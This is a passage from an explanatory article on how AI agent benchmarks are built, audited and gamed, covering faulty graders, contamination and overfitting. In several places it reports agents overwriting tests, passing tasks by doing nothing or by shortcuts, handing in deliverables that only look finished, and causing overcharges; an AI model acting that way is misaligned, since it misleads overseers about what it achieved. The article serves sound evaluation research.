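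The article offers two explanations for the dominant component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. The second component is weak evidence for unrelated abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters for a capability profile because, if developers improve separate abilities together, search and writing scores can correlate for years and then diverge when a company trains for only one of them.

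These correlations are also higher when the models compared were released years apart, because such models differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out. By contrast, *APTBench* (2025) found weak, mostly negative correlations between four agent benchmarks and general benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. One possible reason is that the general improvement that separates old models from new ones does not separate models of similar strength. A buyer usually chooses among current models, so correlations within one generation are more relevant.

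A large first component doesn't establish a common ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, the first component explained 48.7% of the variation, nearly as much as in Epoch AI's data. But the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with ranks, the comparison with random data supported no factor, so they concluded that the data don't establish an underlying safety factor. Older studies disagree about the number of factors, with one finding three and another only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this to data that don't meet the method's requirements, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities.

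*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to agents' behavior in 12 tasks and finds six factors, including how much an agent analyses each observation before it acts and how often it uses words like "never" and "always". These factors describe an agent's style, and a deliberate agent can still fail a task.

None of these studies compares search, decision-making and content scores for the same agents, so a builder would have to test whether the three are distinct. The plain correlation between two scores is misleading here, because measurement error lowers it. Psychometricians correct for this with the reliability of each score, which is the correlation between results on two equivalent sets of tasks:

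corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose search and decision scores have a correlation of 0.60 across agents, and each has a reliability of 0.65. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92, so the two scores rank agents almost identically apart from noise. If each score had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.63, and reporting both scores would be informative. Short subtests are usually unreliable, so 15 tasks per capability may be too few to distinguish these cases.

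### One total or a profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the two-parameter model but uses whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. An AI model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, so the index can compare models from different years even after an old benchmark is saturated. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

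An index value means little without converting it into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI does with a chart. The set of benchmarks also changes over time, with seven added in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster recent progress on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a set of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. According to the article, the three measures with faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Content creation may not have improved at the same rate.

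In other composites, the builders choose the weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASIWorld*, put 14 agents into a shared survival game for seven hours and scored each from 0 to 100 on survival, combat, building and crafting. The weights in the total depend on how much content each area of the game has and how long its chains of prerequisites are. The published totals fit weights of 20%, 35%, 15% and 30%. These are five of the October 2026 results, with a last column that weights all four areas equally:

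| Model | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Published total | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 48.7 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 47.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 46.0 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 | 46.3 |

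Claude Opus 5.5 came first although it built nothing. With equal weights, it would be sixth of the 14. Both sets of weights are defensible, so the ranking at the top mostly reflects the weights the game's designers chose. The profile has two weaknesses. An agent that spends hours on a house has less time for combat, so a zero for building may be a choice rather than an inability. Lin and colleagues also ran the game only once.

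DuMateBench bases 30% of its final score on a checklist and 70% on an LLM judge's quality ratings. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the Claude Code scaffold scores 78.3 and OpenClaw scores 78.0. If the checklist counted for less than about 22%, OpenClaw would score higher.

An average of stage scores can also be a poor guide to how often an agent completes the whole job. Agent 1 in the supplier example averages 80% over the three stages and passes half the tasks. An agent that scores 100% on search, 40% on decisions and 100% on memos has the same average but passes only 40% of the tasks. When a job needs every stage, the product of the stage scores predicts success better than their average.

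*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores the records of 119 research runs by AI agents on four axes: whether the agent's claims rest on evidence, whether its experiments answer its questions, whether it revises ideas that fail, and whether it avoids cheating the evaluation. It reports no total, and each axis score is an equally weighted average of that axis's measures. The average omits a measure if the record contains fewer than five opportunities to show the behaviour measured, and an axis with no usable measures has no score.

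The October 2026 results show the risk of adding scores on such axes together. On tasks in which agents train language models, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.78 on evidence, 0.83 on avoiding cheating and 0.08 on experiments, with no score for revision. The paper explains that models score low on experiments when their records omit their reasoning, because the grader can't find the question that an experiment was meant to answer. A total score would have ranked the model lower because of this omission.

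A buyer choosing one agent still needs a total, but can calculate it by weighting the scores in the profile to match the work. Suppose that 70 of every 100 jobs in a purchasing department need only a search, 20 need a search and a choice, and 10 need a search, a choice and a memo. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all pass half of the full supplier tasks, but on this mix they would complete about 72, 55 and 85 jobs.

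## Audits: faulty tasks, faulty graders and coarse scores

A buyer can reweight a capability profile only if its scores are sound. Auditors check the scores by reading the tasks, the grading programs and the records of past runs, usually without testing any new agents.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

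Bean and colleagues also report that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The true share is probably higher, because their detailed results list 42.6% for earlier benchmarks alone. Reused data can carry over choices made for another purpose. For example, mathematics contests that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score on their problems is weak evidence of skill at harder arithmetic.

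The percentages are approximate, since chance-corrected agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only 0.52. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and agent benchmarks can have further faults in their tools and environments.

### Ten agent benchmarks and a checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 agent benchmarks that leading developers use and compiled a checklist for finding faults in tasks, graders and reporting. The checklist has 43 items, according to the team's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had graders that could pass failed work or reject good work, and eight did not disclose known weaknesses.

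These are some of the faults they measured in 2025:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | A program that does nothing passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | The tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
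| WebArena | Simulated websites | The grader ignores extra text, and nobody had validated the LLM judge | Up to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Desktop computer | The grader looks for page elements that websites have since changed | 28 points too low |

A count of seven out of ten does not show how large the faults are. The error in WebArena is smaller than many gaps between models, while the one in SWE-Lancer could make a score meaningless. The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit, because 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%) were broken and an agent would lose 28 points only if it had really completed all 13.

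In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the final database matches the original. A program that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The supplier task would have the same fault if no supplier met every condition and the grader checked only that the agent had placed no order. An agent that never opened the folder would pass. A better grader would also require the agent to name the condition that each supplier fails.

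In WebArena, one agent had to calculate how long a route takes. The grader accepted its answer of "45 + 8 minutes", although the right answer was 63 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security flaws. The grader had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had not run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

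In April 2026 a Berkeley team found that an agent could pass eight major agent benchmarks, most with perfect scores, without doing the tasks (reported in Buntz 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

### Repairs

Several of these benchmarks now have repaired versions. Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, added corrections from outside audits to the airline, shop and telecom tasks of its successor, τ³-bench. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, has a version called *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, vague instructions or flight dates that have already passed. For *WebArena Verified*, researchers checked all 812 tasks and replaced the grader's loose text matching. For the one agent they tested, the new grader rejected about 11% fewer good answers.

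OSWorld took the most work to correct. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 corrections, which took roughly ten people two months, although the lab had already spent more than 400 hours on checks before the first release. Some faults appeared only when agents solved tasks in ways nobody had expected. For example, one task was to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. An agent can reasonably change the spacing of the empty line between them or leave it alone, so the grader has to accept both.

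OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks, along with an audit trail that includes the requirements its tests assume but its instructions omit.

A repair also changes what the score measures. Epoch AI warns that comparisons of OSWorld scores over time are unreliable because the maintainers keep updating the instructions. Version numbers can help by showing which old results are still usable. In Terminal-Bench 4.0's scheme, a change in the first digit means agents have to attempt the tasks again, a change in the second means old runs only need regrading, and a change in the third means old scores remain valid.

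Regrading can also introduce errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded saved runs from τ²-bench with newer versions of its grader. On the airline tasks, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking. On four sets of telecom runs, the grader rebuilt the simulated phone without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the grader reported them like any other result.

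### How faults distort difficulty

Impossible tasks, such as the one with the supplier page that never loads, look hard. They distort the results of a difficulty-aware benchmark more than those of an ordinary one, because sorting tasks by estimated difficulty puts the impossible ones in the hardest group. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of them impossible, and the builder labels the 20 hardest "expert". All ten impossible tasks end up in that group. An agent that solves every sound task scores 90% overall but only 50% at the expert level, and a reader would conclude that it struggles with hard problems.

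Terminal-Bench (2026) contained faulty tasks, and in May 2026 its maintainers repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In nine of them, outside software had changed since the release, and in eight a valid solution could run out of time or memory. Others had instructions that did not match the tests. Some tasks had never been solved by any agent before the repairs, but none remained unsolved afterwards. The score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold rose by 12.1 points.

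Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grader. These faults roughly halved the measured score. Across 13 models, the average chance of passing a task five times out of five (pass^5) was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%.

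The method partly explains this contrast. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent had failed. They checked each task by hand, but starting from failures made them less likely to find faults that made a task too easy, so most of the faults they found lowered scores.

A leaky task, which an agent can pass without doing the work, looks easy. A program that does nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks but only about 6% of the shop tasks. An agent's raw scores in the two settings start from different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of customer service is harder.

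Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to check the results for easy tasks that agents always fail, which may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on difficult tasks, which may have found a shortcut. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Such tasks have negative discrimination in the two-parameter model.

Neither pattern reveals a shortcut that only strong agents can find. Success on a task with such a shortcut rises with ability, as it does on a sound task, so the statistical model will fit it well and someone has to read the runs to find the shortcut.

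### Pass or fail can be too coarse

Even a benchmark with no faults can become saturated. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that the scoring is often to blame, though the usual remedy is to write harder tasks. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate problems.

A single pass or fail carries little information. Dong and colleagues sort agents into tiers, which are groups of agents that a statistical test can't tell apart. On 1 September 2026 the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other and formed one tier. None of the 45 possible pairs differed significantly in a test that could usually detect a gap of about six points. The agents still had room to improve, since the ten together had solved only 91% of the tasks.

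Neighbouring agents on that leaderboard were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, but stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's solutions that the grader had accepted. Using the stricter tests reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The stricter tests did narrow the leading group from 23 agents to five.

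The second problem is that pass-or-fail scoring gives no credit for beating the reference solution. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests, and its official contest score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, but the pass-or-fail score did not record by how much.

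Raising the pass mark so that a model must beat the contest's winner separates the newer models into two tiers. But 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then score zero on every contest, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. A run that fails the acceptance check gets 0. Otherwise:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3

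J is the quantity the task measures, such as running time. J_base is its value for a baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong human or expert solution. Suppose a database query initially takes 80 seconds and an expert gets it down to 20. An agent that reaches 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that reaches 20 scores 1, and one that reaches 10 scores log(1/8) / log(1/4) = 1.5. With a pass mark of 20 seconds, the last two agents would get the same result.

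The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, and two successive improvements should earn the sum of their separate credits. Only a logarithm meets both requirements and is continuous. It also keeps a few tasks from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks would supply 79% of a score proportional to J, but they supply 11% of the logarithmic score.

Capping each task's score at 3 limits the effect of weak reference solutions. In one task of SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about speeding up software, the expert made the program only 0.1% faster. Without the cap, that task would account for a third of an agent's total score.

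Graded scores helped mainly where many runs had already beaten the reference:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with the graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

The tiers cover the top ten models, or all seven on SWE-fficiency. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the models, but the graded score made them harder to tell apart.

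Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks in which the grader measures a quantity, compares it with a threshold and then discards the measurement. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. With three attempts per task, the results are good evidence of differences on single tasks but weak evidence for an overall ranking. The comparison, from November 2026, does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

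The method only works when a task has a quantity with room for improvement. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks had one, and none did in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. In the supplier task, no permitted choice beats supplier C, so an agent can't score above the reference unless it may also negotiate prices. A search question with one right answer has no such quantity. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't cover work graded by rubric, as in GDPval, so a benchmark builder still needs to compare pieces of work with each other to measure content creation.

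### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't trust a pass rate until they have read the logs, which record the agent's instructions, each step it took and how the grader judged the result. They sort the threats that logs can reveal into three categories.

**An agent's score may misstate its capability.** An agent can score too high by finding a shortcut or altering the grading program. Its score can also be too low if a tool is missing, the grader is too strict, or the model refuses the task and the grader records a failure. Overly strict number checks on the CORE-Bench benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

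**The capability a benchmark measures may not carry over to real use.** In a METR study, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions.

**A task scored as a success may still include a dangerous action.** Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount. The score also doesn't distinguish a coding agent that failed because of a typing error from one that failed because it deleted part of the project.

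Kirgis and colleagues illustrate the last two threats with 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Both models are now old, but a company today could run the same check when choosing between two agents with equal scores.

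Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better benchmarks is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. OSWorld's 300 corrections after 400 hours of checking support this claim. They also reject the view that only results matter and that any shortcut that works is therefore a success. A benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, they argue, and a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test will not work there.

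The hardest objection to answer is that long logs need LLM judges, which have faults of their own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. Their results support this only in part. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that people had judged faulty, but it also flagged 12 that they considered sound. A separate human audit by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25. LLM judges therefore seem good enough to list tasks that may be faulty, and even people disagree about the final verdict on a few.

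Logs can also be wrong. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, a specialised one written for the benchmark and a general one. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. Liu found that the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general scaffold often ended its conversations in another way. The grader had scored 98% of the runs with the specialised scaffold but only 51% of those with the general one, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures. Grading every run raised the general scaffold's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

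Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the database, the weakness Zhu and colleagues had found. But the general scaffold's score also rose on tasks that require a change, from 28% to 33%, so some runs stored as failures had really succeeded.

Another error in HAL added the grader's actions to the records of the agents' actions. The grader carries out the right actions itself to find the correct final database. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, yet the log showed a complete correct solution. Anyone scoring search or decision-making from those logs would have credited the agent with the grader's work. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026.

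Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs that the grader judged, and that logs record who took each action. Both changes are easy to make.

### Scaffold, budget and hardware

Even with sound tasks and a sound grader, the score depends on conditions that results tables often omit. These are some measured effects:

| What changed | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Gemini 3 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.8% to 73.9% |
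| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.1% to 68.9% |
| Number of steps allowed | o3 on OSWorld-Verified, July 2025 | 9.1% to 23.0% |
| Memory and processor limits | A Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, February 2026 | 6 points |
| Five times the memory | A Claude model on 227 SWE-bench tasks, February 2026 | 1.5 points |
| Nothing, only a different run | Three models on SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points |

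The scaffold figures come from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which came out in May 2026. The best scaffold also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro did better in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, than in Google's Gemini CLI, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Terminus 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same in Terminus 2 and Gemini CLI.

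Budgets matter most on long tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about as much as the last. A benchmark with a low cap measures what an agent can do with few tokens. That may be what a buyer wants to know, but performance with a large budget is a different ability.

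Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of memory and processor limits. At the strictest level, the system stopped any program that exceeded its allowance for even a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the allowance, these errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the agents whose programs had been stopped would have failed anyway. With allowances larger than that, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points because agents could install large software packages and run heavy tests.

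In one task, some models first install standard data-science tools, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit therefore determines which approach passes and changes the task's estimated difficulty. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allowance and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 calibrated its tasks this way and gave each one a time limit of eight hours.

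Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. That threshold may be too low for single runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between repeated evaluations of the same agent. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so two equally good agents could finish four points apart by chance.

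## Overfitting: whether scores hold on new tasks and in real work

Even a sound benchmark loses value as developers work to raise their scores on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually shortened to "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. In benchmarks, the result is overfitting, where scores rise more than the ability they are meant to measure.

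### How scores become inflated

**Contamination** means that benchmark tasks or answers reach the model. This can happen in training, if the training text includes a web page with the questions. A search agent can also find the answers during the test, because researchers post answer keys on code-sharing sites and quote sample questions in papers. An agent that pastes part of a hard question into a search engine may land on such a page by accident, and the chance grows with every search. A correct answer found this way is no evidence that the agent could have found the fact any other way.

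**Repeated selection** inflates scores even if no model has seen an answer. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a scaffold, and each has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 public tasks. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score on average about 59% on the public tasks but 50% on new ones. With 500 public tasks, the best version would score about 54% on them.

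A developer can **train a model on look-alike tasks** with only a description of the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* notes that HCAST, the suite behind most of METR's longer tasks, publishes a summary of each task. Its author believes that most of the few tasks in the two-to-four-hour range were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise a model's time horizon by training it on such contests. The post has no evidence that anyone did this. Training on similar tasks may also make a model more useful, as when practice on many purchasing tasks produces a better purchasing agent. The training has caused overfitting if the gain disappears on tasks that don't resemble the benchmark.

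**Satisfying the grader without doing the work** can be accidental, as with the program that passed τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. In a more elaborate case from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this.

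### What separate scores change

Separate scores make some of these problems easier to detect. An agent that does nothing gets zero for search, even if its final answer is right. Requiring a source for every number, as Deep Research Bench does, prevents an agent from getting credit for a remembered price. A checkpoint for the 3D model would have caught the false bathroom picture. Difficulty estimates also help, because an agent that passes very hard tasks but fails much easier ones may have seen the hard ones before.

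But separate scores also give developers more targets, and each score is based on fewer tasks. If the 100 tasks in the scaffold example are divided equally among search, decision-making and content creation, each score has a standard error of almost 9 points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions would then get about 66% on any one capability. A company could also advertise only the highest of an agent's three scores, which would average about 57% for an agent whose true success rate is 50% on all three.

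Small samples can make close rankings unreliable on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which has more than 600 tasks in six business areas. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led the human-resources area with 43.33%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 39.17%. These percentages are consistent with 52 and 47 passes out of 120, and a difference of five passes could easily be due to chance.

Process metrics, which score how an agent works, can also become training rewards. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train search agents by reinforcement learning, which scores each of a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Normally the reward depends only on the final answer. If several attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

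ARBOR adds a reward for the quality of the search. A language model compares a good attempt with a bad one and drafts rubrics about matters such as how to phrase queries, how to use evidence and when to stop. The system keeps a draft only if it gives different attempts different scores and those scores rise with the correctness of the answers. It merges the surviving drafts into general rubrics. At each training step, an LLM judge compares pairs of attempts under two of the rubrics, and the system adds the result to the ordinary reward:

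total reward = answer score + λ × (process score − average process score of the attempts at that question)

The constant λ sets how much the process counts. The system deletes a rubric when its scores stop varying or stop tracking whether the answers are correct.

With ARBOR, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 61.1% accuracy on four sets of questions as graded by an LLM judge, compared with 56.9% for the best ordinary method. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose less, from 47.1% to 48.9%, so the size of the gain depends on how answers are graded. ARBOR is evidence that process metrics can be good training rewards as long as the trainer keeps checking them against answers. A public benchmark with fixed process metrics has no such check. If a developer trained a model directly on its search score, the model could learn to search in the way the metrics reward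 without finding more facts.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of contamination. Its 500 bug reports and their human fixes are all public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why OpenAI dropped it. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

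At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the instructions did not mention. For example, one test required a particular function name, so it rejected correct repairs that used another. Other tests checked for extra features that the instructions left out. If no agent could fairly pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest score an agent could fairly get on the full benchmark would be about 84%.

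An agent can pass such a task if it learned the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the Django software project, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so such knowledge may have raised the model's score by as much as six points on those tasks alone. It may also have helped on sound tasks, where passes that relied on memory look the same as other passes.

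OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. GPT-5 received each task with its solution and had 15 turns to get another model (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to reveal what it remembered. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. A further model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the test shows little about how much that raised their scores.

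OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there in its tests. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The company withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would yield only 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete repairs, and others have requirements that a model could only guess or remember.

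### New and reworded tasks

A direct test for overfitting is to give agents new tasks and see whether their scores fall. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers scored the agents on public tasks and then on hidden ones. Among 20 teams that competed on planning, the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. The correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69.

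Among the 13 teams that competed on carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so this is little evidence either way. The planning result is firmer, though the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, which makes their public order partly arbitrary.

PHMForge, another study described by Patel and colleagues, used 99 tasks about predicting equipment failures. When the researchers rewrote requests in the loose language of machine operators, the success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. Success rates also differed by equipment, with 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors.

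These drops may have causes other than overfitting. The hidden planning tasks may have been harder than the public ones, and motors may be harder to diagnose than bearings. A loosely worded request may leave out information the agent needs. A low score on such requests is still useful to a company whose staff write that way, but it doesn't mean the agent memorised the original wording.

A benchmark builder can separate difficulty from overfitting by testing a reference group that can't have seen the public tasks. LiveBrowseComp used people, who found the old and new search questions about equally hard. Older models also work if their training ended before the benchmark came out. Suppose the older models score 50% on the public tasks and 45% on the new ones, while a recent model falls from 80% to 65%. The older models' drop is 0.2 on the logit scale, which estimates how much harder the new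 tasks are. Lowering the recent model's public score by 0.2 logits gives a predicted score of about 77% on the new tasks. Its actual score is 12 points lower, probably because of overfitting.

This calculation treats all tasks in a set as equally hard, so a full Rasch fit would be more accurate. Older models can also be a poor reference group if the new tasks require a skill that only recent models have.

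### From passing tests to useful work

A score may hold up on new test tasks and still poorly predict how useful an agent is at work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) tested this with pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

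The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had adopted all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

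The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at release. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but not enough to determine whether the gap is growing.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. Better prompts might have fixed many of the style faults. However, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally require. The gap would exist even without overfitting, because the benchmark's tests never checked whether the code was easy to read.

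The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter standard to a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI, it has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. The projects include 3D models, advertisements, music and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

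| Model | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the benchmark's release (2025) | 2.5% | – |
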